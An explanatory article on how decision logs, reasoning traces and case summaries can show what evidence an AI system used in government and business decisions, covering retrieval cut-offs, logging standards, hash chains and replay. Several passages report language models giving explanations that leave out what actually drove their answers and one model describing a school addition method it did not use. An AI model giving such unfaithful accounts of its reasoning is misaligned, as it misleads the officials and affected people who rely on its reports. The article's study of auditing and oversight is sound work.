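# AI decision logs and reasoning summaries as records of the evidence a system used

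## What it means for a record to show the evidence a system used

Governments, banks and hospitals use AI systems to decide cases, or to help an official decide them. Such a decision can leave several written records: an automatic log, text the AI model wrote on the way to its answer, a summary prepared for the official, and the reasons sent to the person affected. People consult these records to find out what evidence the decision was based on. How much they can learn from a record depends on who or what wrote it and on exactly what they want to know.

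Suppose a woman applies for a temporary permit to live abroad and has to show that she will go home when it expires. She submits 40 documents. Document 31 is a letter in which her employer promises to give her the job back when she returns. The immigration office processes the application with software built on a language model, a program that produces text. The model drafts an assessment, and an official signs a refusal on the ground that her ties to home are weak. The letter is about the best evidence she has of those ties. What record could show whether it played any part in the decision?

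### Five claims about one letter

To say that the system "used" document 31 can mean any of the following:

- The letter was on file. It belonged to the case file, which is everything submitted or held that bears on the decision.
- The letter reached the model. Its contents were in the model input, the exact text, images and instructions that the model received for this one output.
- The letter influenced the output. Changing or removing it would have changed the output or its probability, a relation called reliance (the definition has exceptions, for instance where a second document carries the same fact).
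- The output mentions the letter.
- A human weighed the letter before deciding.

A document can be stored without reaching the model, or reach the model without affecting its output. For example, an office may store all 40 documents in a file while its software passes only the first 30 to the model. Even if a letter in the file does reach the model, the model could recommend refusal with a probability of 90 per cent with or without it. Only a test of reliance, which means running the model again on an altered file, would show that the letter had no effect.

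Suppose removing the letter raises the probability of refusal from 70 to 90 per cent. The letter helped the applicant, though not enough to prevent refusal, and the assessment may still not mention it. The letter could also have hurt her. If the letterhead shows that the firm has a branch in the country she wants to enter, the model may be more likely to refuse her because of it, while the draft mentions only "limited evidence of ties".

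Experiments can easily produce omissions like this. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, compared with the same questions without it. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested credited the expert in 1.8 per cent of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent. The models named in the experiment are small, and the rates may not carry over to a large commercial system. But they show that an explanation can leave out what decided the answer, so an assessment that omits document 31 is poor evidence that the letter had no effect.

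Mentioning the letter in the draft does not ensure that a person reads about it. The draft may describe document 31 correctly in its fourth paragraph, but an official with sixty files to close that day may read only the recommendation before signing.

A record can also mention evidence that did not affect the result, and this is where a mention is most likely to mislead. A model instructed to list the documents it received will list the employer's letter even if removing the letter would change nothing in the refusal except that line. An official can also weigh a letter that the software dropped, by opening the file herself. And a decision can cite evidence that was never on file. Minfin's *Канада відмовила науковій співробітниці у посвідці на проживання* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's retelling of a Toronto Star story, describes a McMaster University researcher with a background in immunology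 whose application for permanent residence Canada refused. The refusal letter cited job duties in robot assembly and electronics that appeared nowhere in her application. Minfin blames AI-generated text that an officer probably signed without noticing. This account is second-hand and includes a guess, but the mismatch between letter and file would be a defect whoever had written the letter.

### The records and their writers

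Five kinds of record may survive a decision like the permit refusal.

| Record | What it is | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | A record of the system's inputs, steps, outputs and versions for one decision | Ordinary software, automatically, as the system runs |
| Reasoning trace (also "chain of thought") | Text that a model writes to itself before its answer | The model that gives the answer |
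| Reasoning summary | A shorter text describing the trace, which the user sees in place of the trace | A model, possibly a different one |
| Case summary | A condensation of the case file for a human decision-maker to read | A model, before the official decides |
| Stated reasons | The explanation given to the person affected or to a court | The official, sometimes starting from a model's draft or from standard wording |

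Unlike the other records, the decision log is copied by software rather than composed. If it holds the full model input, anyone can search it for the employer's letter and determine whether the letter reached the model, but the log can't show more than that. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for how institutions should build such systems, states that an audit trail assembled from logs is evidence of how the system behaved but does not contain the reasoning itself.

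The case summary can affect the decision as well as record something about it, because it comes before the decision and a busy official may read it instead of the 40 documents. If the model leaves out document 31, a letter, the official may never learn that the letter exists.

### How a model turns an input into an output

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some of the numbers from other tokens' lists into each token's list, and further arithmetic transforms the result. By the upper layers, the numbers at the end of the input combine information from the employer's letter, the bank statements and the office's instructions. The arithmetic depends on billions of settings, called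 weights, which training adjusted until the model predicted text well. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The word "refuse" appears in the assessment because this calculation gave it a high enough probability for the software to pick it.

No step in the procedure records which document changed that probability. The letter's influence, if it had any, is spread across a vast number of multiplications and additions, mixed with the influence of 39 other documents and the training data. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes billions of computations for every word. The immigration office could save all the intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations, but it would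 have only an enormous table without labels. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a work on how courts might review AI-assisted government, argues for a new kind of official record and places the reasons for an AI decision, "if anywhere", in activation patterns that people cannot currently interpret.

Attention does assign a number to how much each token takes from each other token, and some researchers have read those numbers as an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cites several studies that cast doubt on this reading. Other methods recover some information from the activations. In March 2025, however, Anthropic reported that its tracing tools captured only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand what they found for a prompt of tens of words, which is far shorter than forty documents.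 Eftekharizadeh adds that finding information in the activations proves only that it is present, since it may not affect the result. Researchers therefore mostly rely on what *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls observable influence, which they test by changing one thing in the input and watching the output.

A reasoning trace is a harder case because every token the model writes becomes input for the next. If the trace contains the sentence "the employer's letter is undated and deserves little weight", the model uses that sentence as input when it produces the recommendation, and the sentence may well affect the result. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a trace may be more closely tied to the answer if, as some argue, the written steps are a necessary part of the computation on hard problems.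 They still think it unsafe to rely on a trace as an explanation without further checks, because the computation runs along many paths at once and a single line of prose can follow at most one. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this mismatch comes from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones because the basic design is the same.

An explanation that someone requests after the answer is weaker evidence of what the system used. Eftekharizadeh points out that the model produces it in a separate computation, with the finished answer as part of the input, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer. The model may construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

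### Faithful, accurate and plausible

An explanation is accurate if its statements about the case are true, plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it correctly reports what influenced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that also separates faithfulness from accuracy, by distinguishing a description of how the model arrived at an answer from a sound argument for that answer.

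Addition gives the clearest example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic reports that the model added 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the result, the model described the method children learn at school: add six and nine to make fifteen, write the five, and carry the one. That method does give 95, but the explanation was wrong as a report of what the model had just done.

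The explanation in the permit case can also be unfaithful. Suppose the assessment reads, "The applicant owns no property at home and has no dependants there." Both facts are true, and an official would find them persuasive. But if the model would have recommended approval for the same file with a different nationality, the explanation omits a factor that affected the recommendation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility instead. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that he takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be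 the worst thing to give him. Researchers have to use indirect tests of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

The confusion is common even among specialists. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is a true account of the model's computation. In law and finance, 3 of 13 papers did so, but that sample is too small to say much about the field.

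An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and must leave something out, so no one should ask for complete faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to name all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate. That standard seems about right for the permit. The applicant doesn't need a layer-by-layer account, but she does need to know which document decided the outcome.

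*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found, however, that a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict how the model behaves. In all five model families, it helped more than a different model's explanation of the same answer, so these explanations carry some information about the model that wrote them. But this result is an average, and explanations can improve predictions across a thousand files even if one of them omits a document the model used.

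*Follow the Norm* (2026) questions this standard. It argues that when an institution has to account for a decision, critics judge the explanation it offers and not the hidden process behind it, so a model's rationale is worth auditing even if the model composed it after the decision. This is correct in that the applicant can challenge a stated reason that is unlawful or contradicts the file without knowing anything about the model's activations. But she still can't tell from the rationale whether the letter affected the decision.

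### What depends on the answer

Her next move depends on which claim failed. If the letter never reached the model and the official read only the model's draft, she can ask for a new decision on the complete file. If the official read the letter and gave it little weight, she has to argue about the weight or send better proof. Applicants often can't tell from a refusal letter which of these happened. In Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*, the Ottawa lawyer Jacqueline Bonisteel describes Canadian visa refusals made up of standard lines, with "no sign of engagement with the evidence". She believes that officers now spend less time on each file and, under pressure to finish, do not look closely at what applicants sent in. The immigration department replies that its tools generate summaries for officers, but that trained officers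 make every refusal after a full human review. The letters alone don't show who is right, because an officer can send the same standard lines after a careful reading or a hurried one. The number of immigration cases reaching Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, an increase that some lawyers link in part to automation and the department attributes to multiple factors.

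The official who signs the decision also has a stake, because she answers for it and cannot know what a case summary left out unless she goes back to the file. Others rarely check the summaries for her. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by a British campaign group, found that specialists at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had checked 0.3 per cent of the AI summaries of asylum cases generated between April and July 2026. Claimants do not learn that AI summarised their case.

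An auditor looks for faults that recur across many files, and so needs to know which model version, instructions and settings were in use at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) discusses the case of a bank whose mortgage assistant steered a customer to an unsuitable loan. The paper notes that in many current systems, the information an investigator would want is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

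Courts are the last to review a decision, and they depend on the records others kept. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) tell American judges to ask whether an algorithm, a human or some combination made a judicial decision, and whether the documentation allows review and appeal. Challenges to administrative decisions like the permit face a further hurdle, the presumption of full consideration, under which a court assumes that the decision-maker considered all the evidence on file unless someone shows otherwise. Where this presumption applies, the applicant has to prove that the official did not consider document 31, largely from records that the immigration office and its software produced.

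## How parts of a case file fail to reach the model

Before a language model can process a case file, other software has to turn the documents into a single input. It converts each file to text or images, splits long texts into passages, searches for the passages that seem relevant, trims the result to a length limit and inserts what is left into a prompt alongside the office's instructions. Not every product takes every step, but the employer's letter can be lost at any of them. The makers document many of the rules for these steps, so an office can often find out in advance what its software will leave out.

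### Conversion and text recognition

The file format partly determines what the model receives from a document. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's programming interface (API) sends the model both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word or PowerPoint file, without embedded pictures or charts. Suppose the applicant photographed her employer's letter and pasted the photo into a Word document under the heading "Proof of employment". The model would receive the heading but not the letter. If she saved the same document as a PDF, the model would also receive the letter as part of a page image.

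Where a user uploads a file can also affect what reaches the model. According to OpenAI's help page *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a PDF attached to a prompt keeps its images, but only the text is extracted if the same PDF is stored in a project's files. Extraction may find no text in a scanned letter.

Offices run optical character recognition (OCR) on scans to turn the images into text. In *AI Document Summaries*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic, Lojo advises readers to check the text against the image, especially names, dates, decimal points and negative signs. A misread character leaves no visible gap in the text. If OCR turns 2027 into 2021 in the employer's letter, the promised job would appear to have lapsed years ago.

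Models that read page images directly also have limits. Google shrinks large pages to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels before its Gemini models process them, and advises users to avoid blurry pages. OpenAI's API has a detail setting for page images, and OpenAI recommends high detail for small print. The setting defaults to low for models before GPT-5.6 and to high for GPT-5.6 and later models. An office that switches to a newer model may therefore get a better reading of the same scan without changing anything else.

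Whole sections of a spreadsheet can fail to reach the model. OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model, so the input also contains text that nobody submitted. According to Lojo's account of Google's documentation, the Gemini API reads only the first sheet of a workbook. If the applicant's bank exports one sheet per account, her savings may be on the second. Gemini Notebook, another Google product, combines several tabs of a Google Sheets file, up to 100,000 tokens. But Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* warns that it does not import footnotes or comments from Google files, so if an employer put the return date in a footnote, the model would not receive it.

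In all these cases the upload succeeds. Lojo points out that a list of supported formats describes which files a product accepts, and a user who sees "upload complete" learns only that the product accepted the file. The rules for what the model receives from each format also change. According to one version of Google's Gemini documentation, every format except PDF arrives as plain text, while Lojo describes Word and PowerPoint files whose embedded images are included. To reconstruct an old decision, an auditor needs the rules that applied on the day it was made.

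### Splitting and indexing

When a case file is too long to send whole, software usually splits it into passages and builds a search index. In OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the default passage is 800 tokens long, or about a page and a quarter by OpenAI's estimate that 128,000 tokens hold roughly 200 pages. Each passage starts 400 tokens after the one before, so most sentences appear in two passages, though the first 400 tokens of a document appear in only one.

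Splitting a document into passages can separate a statement from the words that give it meaning, even though no text is deleted. Lojo's example is a pricing table cut off from its exclusions. In a long letter, the applicant's name may be on the first page and the promise on the third. If the passage with the promise reads "we will keep the post open until her return", a search for her name may miss it.

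To make passages searchable, the software computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Some text can be lost at this step without an error. Google's *Get text embeddings* gives a limit of 2,048 tokens per text, with any excess "silently truncated". Google's *TextEmbeddingPredictionParams* confirms that this is the default; if a programmer turns it off, text that is too long causes an error. An office that used passages of 3,000 tokens would leave the last 952 tokens of each out of the index. A search could still find such a passage by its opening, but not by a promise in its final paragraph. The sample reply in Google's *Text embeddings API* includes a field that shows whether the service truncated the text, but somebody has to record it.

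Other systems stop partway through a document. Adobe states that Experience Manager, its content management system, may stop extracting text from large PDFs at 100,000 characters, and that this is intentional. In the Microsoft Learn forum thread *I tried to upload a document as an Azure OpenAI Studio Chat*, a user asks why the software indexed only part of a document. The limits given in the answer range from 32,000 characters on the free tier to 16 million on the most expensive tier listed, though they may have changed since. Microsoft's system issues a warning when it cuts a text short, and IBM's Content Search Services writes a message to an error log.

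An official drafting a refusal is unlikely to read either. IBM's *Text extracted from a document during indexing is truncated* even suggests that users might consider the missing text unimportant if searches still work as expected. That is poor advice for a permit file, because a search that misses the letter looks just like a search of a file that never had one. The advice may be adequate for an archive of manuals.

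### A letter that ranks 23rd

Suppose the applicant's 40 documents average 4,400 tokens, or about seven pages. OpenAI's default settings split a document of that length into ten overlapping passages, so the case file becomes 400 passages. The software scores every passage against a search phrase and inserts the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. One version of OpenAI's file search tool inserts at most 20 by default. Twenty passages contain at most 16,000 of the file's 176,000 tokens, about 9 per cent, and less if some of them overlap.

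The score measures how closely a passage resembles the search phrase. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?". A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65 per cent for similarity of meaning, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake still scores 28 per cent. This method is much better than matching words, but it does not measure how much a passage matters to the decision.

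Suppose the software searches the case file for "applicant's ties to home country". The application form, the applicant's cover letter and her family's statements repeat those words, so their passages fill the top of the ranking. Document 31 opens with its only relevant passage, "We will hold her position in the accounts department until 1 September," which ranks 23rd. The software gives the model only the first 20 passages, so it leaves this one out.

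The model then drafts "limited evidence of ties to home country", which may be a fair description of the 20 passages. The office's file list correctly shows document 31 as uploaded and indexed, so an official who checks the draft against the list will find nothing wrong. The draft's wording can mislead the official further. OpenAI's tips for auditing answers include sample instructions for the model to reply "No information found" if it can't find the answer in the document. When the model has only 9 per cent of the file, that reply applies only to that portion.

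The letter would have reached the model if the limit had been 50 passages, the most that OpenAI's *Retrieval* allows, and probably also if the search phrase had been "job after return". But nobody knows beforehand where the decisive passage will rank, and in ChatGPT Enterprise the model writes the search phrase itself. According to OpenAI's help page, some models search once per prompt and others typically search two or three times, but even the latter may struggle when a question needs more than three searches. An assessment with five legal criteria could easily need five searches. Programmers can also set a minimum score, which OpenAI says may exclude useful passages, or restrict the search to a range of dates, in which case a letter filed under the wrong date is never ranked.

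The standard output gives little sign of the loss. OpenAI's sample response from file search shows the search phrase and the files cited in the answer, but its field for search results is empty. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, a programmer has to request those results as additional output. Even a full list of the 20 passages would not name the letter, so someone would have to compare the list with the case file to notice that the letter was missing. They could do that only if the decision log kept the search results.

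### Cutting to a length limit

Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once, and products differ in how they handle a file that exceeds it. ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the input and makes the rest available through search. From a single long document, it takes the first 110,000 tokens. With several documents, it divides 55,000 tokens equally among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains.

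If all 40 documents in the permit case were 4,400 tokens long, each would get 1,375 tokens in the first round and 1,375 in the second, which together cover 62.5 per cent of its text. If the software takes this text from the top of each document, as it does with a single document, the employer's opening sentence reaches the model. The last two and a half pages of each document would reach it only if a search retrieved them. The same letter can therefore reach the model in one product but not in another, even when the case file is identical.

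Programmers who use OpenAI's API directly can choose how it handles a request that is too long. According to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Responses::Response::Truncation*, reference documentation for a programming library, the request fails by default. This is inconvenient but safe, because no one would mistake the error message for an assessment. The alternative setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, so if the office sent its documents one after another, the earliest would be dropped first.

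A tool built for the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a government example of crudely cutting the text that reaches a model. In June 2025 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on software that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had written to find contracts the VA could cancel. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia finished a first version of the tool on his second day at work. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them.

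ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The limit applied both when the model extracted details such as the contract's value and when it judged whether the contract was necessary. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

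The tool's errors had several causes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica attributes such mistakes to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers that the model took for the value. Vague instructions led the tool to flag internet service for VA offices. The model saw only the opening pages of each contract, which helps explain why the tool flagged very few under its instruction to cancel diversity programmes. Procurement experts say those pages are unlikely to mention such programmes. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable from those pages alone.

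One contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model entered "not found" in every field but still labelled the contract "munchable", on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and the contract was presumably administrative. ProPublica does not establish whether the 10,000-character cut caused the "not found" entries. Either way, the tool treated missing information as a reason to cancel. The permit draft does the same when it treats a letter that never arrived as evidence of a lack of ties.

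A reader who saw "not found" in every field had some warning that text had been cut. Most of the justifications contained no such warning, because nearly all of them used some form of the phrase "direct patient care", as if the model had examined the whole contract. ProPublica could identify the cut because it had the code, which Lavingia had also published. A contractor who received only the justification could not have identified it.

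It is less clear how far the tool determined what the VA did. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA said that its employees reviewed each decision several times. Two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

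### Position in a long input

Evidence that remains after these cuts shares the prompt with instructions and other documents, and its position among them can affect how much influence it has. Lojo traces the best-known finding on this to *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper. The models in that study often performed better when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. If the office's software inserts 40 documents in numerical order, the employer's letter is the 31st, about three quarters of the way through.

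Lojo cautions that the result applies to the models and tasks in the study and is not a failure rate for current products. Newer models may handle the middle of an input better, but the 2024 result can't show by how much. On its help page, OpenAI still tells ChatGPT Enterprise customers that fewer, more focused documents generally give more accurate answers, and that the product can have trouble summarising very large documents or comparing several large files. OpenAI gives no figures, and part of the difficulty may come from search rather than from the position of information in the input.

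Unrelated instructions in the prompt can also confuse a model, according to experts who spoke to ProPublica. In the VA tool, the prompt for extracting contract details included rules, irrelevant at that stage, about which services to cancel.

A position effect is harder to detect than a missing passage. A search of the model input will find the letter, complete and correctly transcribed, even if its place in the prompt greatly reduced its influence. Lojo recommends that organisations test their tools on documents with known answers, including a long report with a qualification in the middle and an appendix that changes the main conclusion. In the permit case, the office could move document 31 to the front and compare how often the model recommends refusal before and after the move.

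## What a decision log captures and how it is kept

Months after the refusal, nobody can establish whether the software dropped the employer's letter unless the software recorded enough at the time. Formats for such records are still being settled. In June 2026, the first edition of ISO's international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was in its final production steps. A draft European standard on logging refers to it, according to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* already provides a detailed list of fields for programmers, though it is still marked as in development. It is published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records programs keep of their own operation.

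### One entry, field by field

The entry below is an invented example from the run in which the letter's key passage ranked 23rd and the software sent the model only the top 20 passages. The last column shows what each field can prove about the letter.

| Field | Entry in the permit case | What it can prove about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42:07 | None of the five claims, but it shows which rules and versions applied |
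| Case identifier | P-2041 | None, but it links the entry to the case file |
| Documents available | 40 documents in 400 passages; document 31 has 10 passages | That it was on file |
| Model and prompt version | Requested "assessor"; answered by "assessor-2026-03-02"; office instructions, version 14 | None, but replay needs it |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 100, limit of 20 passages | None, but replay needs them |
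| Search results | Phrase "applicant's ties to home country"; 20 passages from 12 documents, scores 0.81 to 0.62 | That the search did or did not retrieve it, which is strong evidence of whether it reached the model |
| Tool calls | One file search, nothing else | Whether it could have reached the model by another route |
| Model input | Full text, 17,900 tokens | That it reached the model, or did not |
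| Output | "Limited evidence of ties to home country. Recommend refusal." | That the output mentions it, or does not |
| Human edits | None; official opened the draft at 11:05 and did not open document 31 | Some evidence of whether a human weighed it |
| Final action | Official signed the refusal at 11:07 | None |

The model input is the most informative field in the log, although no field proves that the model relied on a particular piece of evidence. A search of the input for "hold her position" finds nothing, so the letter's promise did not reach the model in this run and cannot have directly influenced this output. The same fact could still have reached the model through another document, such as a cover letter that mentions the employer's offer.

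The fields about the official are weaker evidence. She signed two minutes after opening the draft and never opened document 31 on the system, so she probably did not read that document, though she may have seen a paper copy. If she had opened it, the log would prove only that it had been on her screen. An edit would be better evidence, because she could not have added a sentence about the employer's promise without knowing of it.

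OpenTelemetry has fields for most of what the software contributes to this entry. It records the model requested separately from the model that answered, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can point to a particular version such as "gpt-4-0613", which is needed for a replay. It also has fields for the seed, the temperature, the number of tokens, tool calls (the model's requests to use other software) and the identifiers and scores of retrieved documents. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover models, searches and tools, so the office would have to record the official's edits and signature in its own case-handling software.

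However, logging software that follows OpenTelemetry records the instructions, the input, the output, the search phrase and the list of retrieved documents only if a programmer switches them on. The default entry for the permit case would show that a certain model received 17,900 tokens and finished normally. That is still enough to establish that about 90 per cent of the 176,000-token case file cannot have reached the model in that call.

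A log with these fields switched on may still be incomplete, because OpenTelemetry lets logging software shorten long messages and record only a sample of calls. Those practices are reasonable for finding slow servers but not for reconstructing a decision to refuse someone. A letter missing from a shortened entry may well have been in the real input. Comparing the length of the logged text with the recorded token count is a simple way to detect shortening.

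### What was available and what was fetched

If the entry listed only the 20 retrieved passages, a reader would see that document 31 was absent but not why. The applicant may never have submitted it, text recognition may have produced an empty page, or its passage may have ranked 23rd. She would have a good complaint if the office received the letter and its software left it out, but she could do little about the refusal if she forgot to send it.

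OpenTelemetry has a field that identifies the collection the software searched, but none for documents that were available and not retrieved. The collection's name is a poor substitute for a list of those documents, because the contents can change. If the applicant sends a forty-first document in June, an auditor who opens the collection in July will find a document that wasn't there when the software searched it in May.

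The log therefore needs a dated list of the documents in the case file when the model ran, noting whether each one yielded any text. Comparing that list with the search results shows that 28 of the 40 documents contributed nothing. Recording the complete ranking as well would be even better. At 50 characters a line, 400 identifiers and scores take about 20 kilobytes, which is less than a single scanned page usually needs. An auditor could then see that the lowest-ranked passage included scored 0.62 and the passage from the letter scored 0.61, and the applicant could argue that an arbitrary limit had excluded her best evidence.

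The same applies to tools. If the model could have looked up the employer in a company register but did not, only a list of the available tools would reveal this. OpenTelemetry advises against recording that list by default because it can be large.

### A copy, a reference or a fingerprint

An office can copy the full model input into each log entry, or store the documents elsewhere and log a reference to them. OpenTelemetry recommends references for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data, partly because the office can then control access to the content separately.

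The file behind a reference can change. If text recognition misreads 2027 as 2021 in the letter and a clerk later corrects it, an auditor who follows the reference will see 2027 and won't know why the model discounted the letter. A full copy would preserve the misread year. References work only if the office never overwrites a document and gives each new version its own identifier.

Some systems log a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a text. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, always produces 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. If the log stores a fingerprint next to a reference to a file, a reader can check whether the file has changed since then, but can't recover the old version from the fingerprint.

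A fingerprint of the whole input is nearly useless for the applicant's question, because nobody can search it for the employer's letter. An auditor would have to rebuild the entire input, down to the last space, and compare fingerprints. Storing one fingerprint per passage is much more practical. The auditor can then compute the fingerprint of the letter's opening passage and look for it in the list, provided the office still has the passage exactly as its software extracted it. Fingerprints also hide short texts poorly, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "approve" and "refuse" and check which one is in the log.

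### Hash chains

An office that keeps its own log can also edit it. A hash chain makes later edits easier to detect by tying each record to the one before. For record number i, the software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

where H is the hash procedure and h(i−1) is the fingerprint stored with the previous record. Each fingerprint thus depends on every earlier record.

SHA-256 is too long to work through by hand, but a toy procedure shows the idea. The fingerprint starts at 0. For each record, the procedure multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the record, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new fingerprint.

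| Record | Original number | Original fingerprint | Altered number | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents on file | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2. Passages sent to the model | 20 | 9 | 23 | 12 |
| 3. Refusals signed | 1 | 64 | 1 | 85 |

Suppose an employee later changes the 20 in record 2 to 23, so that the letter seems to have reached the model. If she leaves the stored fingerprints alone, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 12 where the log has 9. If she replaces 9 and 64 with 12 and 85, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original 64 elsewhere can detect the change. (The toy procedure is also easy to cheat, since changing 20 to 117 leaves every fingerprint as it was. SHA-256 rules this out in practice.)

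Deleting the newest records is even easier. Without record 3, the fingerprints 40 and 9 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic engineering, notes that a shortened log can be indistinguishable from one that was always short. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this on a chain of 600 entries, with a separately kept fingerprint that covered the first 400. The fingerprint revealed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550. Auditors therefore can't detect records missing from the end by recomputing the chain unless someone outside holds a recent fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic on this point when they write that recomputing a chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it.

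It matters who that someone is. *BioFirewall* acknowledges that in its current release the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it, and so could rewrite both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's log service for its cloud customers, because it requires trust in Amazon as the operator. That trust is misplaced if the operator is a party to the dispute, and the immigration office is a party to every challenge to its refusals. The office could send its latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service each night, and could also print it on the refusal letter so that the applicant holds the proof herself.

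Hash-chained logs are much older than language models. *EmLog* (2017) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey that adds a secret key and replaces it as the log grows, so an intruder who breaks into the machine can't forge the entries made before the break-in. But the scheme does little against an office that holds the first key itself. Another design arranges the fingerprints in a tree, which lets an auditor verify one entry among a million with about 20 fingerprints. The applicant could then check her own entry without seeing anyone else's.

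None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a programming error had recorded all 400 passages as sent, the chain would protect the false number as well as a correct one. A digital signature does not help, because, as Zhou points out, it authenticates only what the signer asserted. The chain also can't show that the log is complete. If an official ran the model three times and the software logged only the run that recommended refusal, the fingerprints would still match. The model provider's bill, if it counts requests, might be the only trace of the other two runs.

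### The 2026 audit-trail architecture

Ojewale and colleagues propose a three-layer design that combines such a chain with records of human approval. In the capture layer, small pieces of code report events as they happen, such as the start of a training run, an evaluation result, a new prompt template or a request to the model. The storage layer adds each event to a log that permits additions but no changes, and links it to the previous event by hash. The third layer lets auditors check the chain, filter events by model or date and export what they need.

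Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, and the two hashes. Particular sectors can add their own fields, such as a record of approval where a rule requires one before a system goes live. Human decisions are logged as separate events. When a manager approves a model or waives a safeguard, the log records her name, her reasons and the scope of the decision.

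This would help an auditor who wants to know which version of the instructions was live on 14 May and who approved it. It would help the applicant less, because the core fields do not include a case identifier or a list of retrieved passages, and the office would have to add them. The trial software records hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview, and nobody could search the hashes for the employer's letter. The paper also says that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not explain what caused what.

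The paper does not report a test in a working organisation. It comes with a small open-source library that runs with common AI tools, and it describes the extra effort as modest but gives no measurements of speed, storage or cost. Its bank and hospital examples are scenarios, not incidents that the system helped to investigate. It calls for field experiments on whether auditors use such logs and whether the logs change anyone's behaviour. The design seems sound for tracing versions and approvals, but it is unknown whether it would work in a busy office.

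### Replay

Replay means running the same model version again on the logged input. A matching output suggests that the log holds what the model received, but even an accurate log can fail to reproduce the original output. Researchers also change the input before a replay to test whether the output depends on the part they changed.

The most common reason a replay differs from the log is random sampling, since software usually picks each token partly at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token, and at zero it always picks that one. If the model has a 90 per cent chance of recommending refusal, about one replay in ten will recommend something else. This does not show that the log is wrong. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random generator, helps, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely"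 to return the same result.

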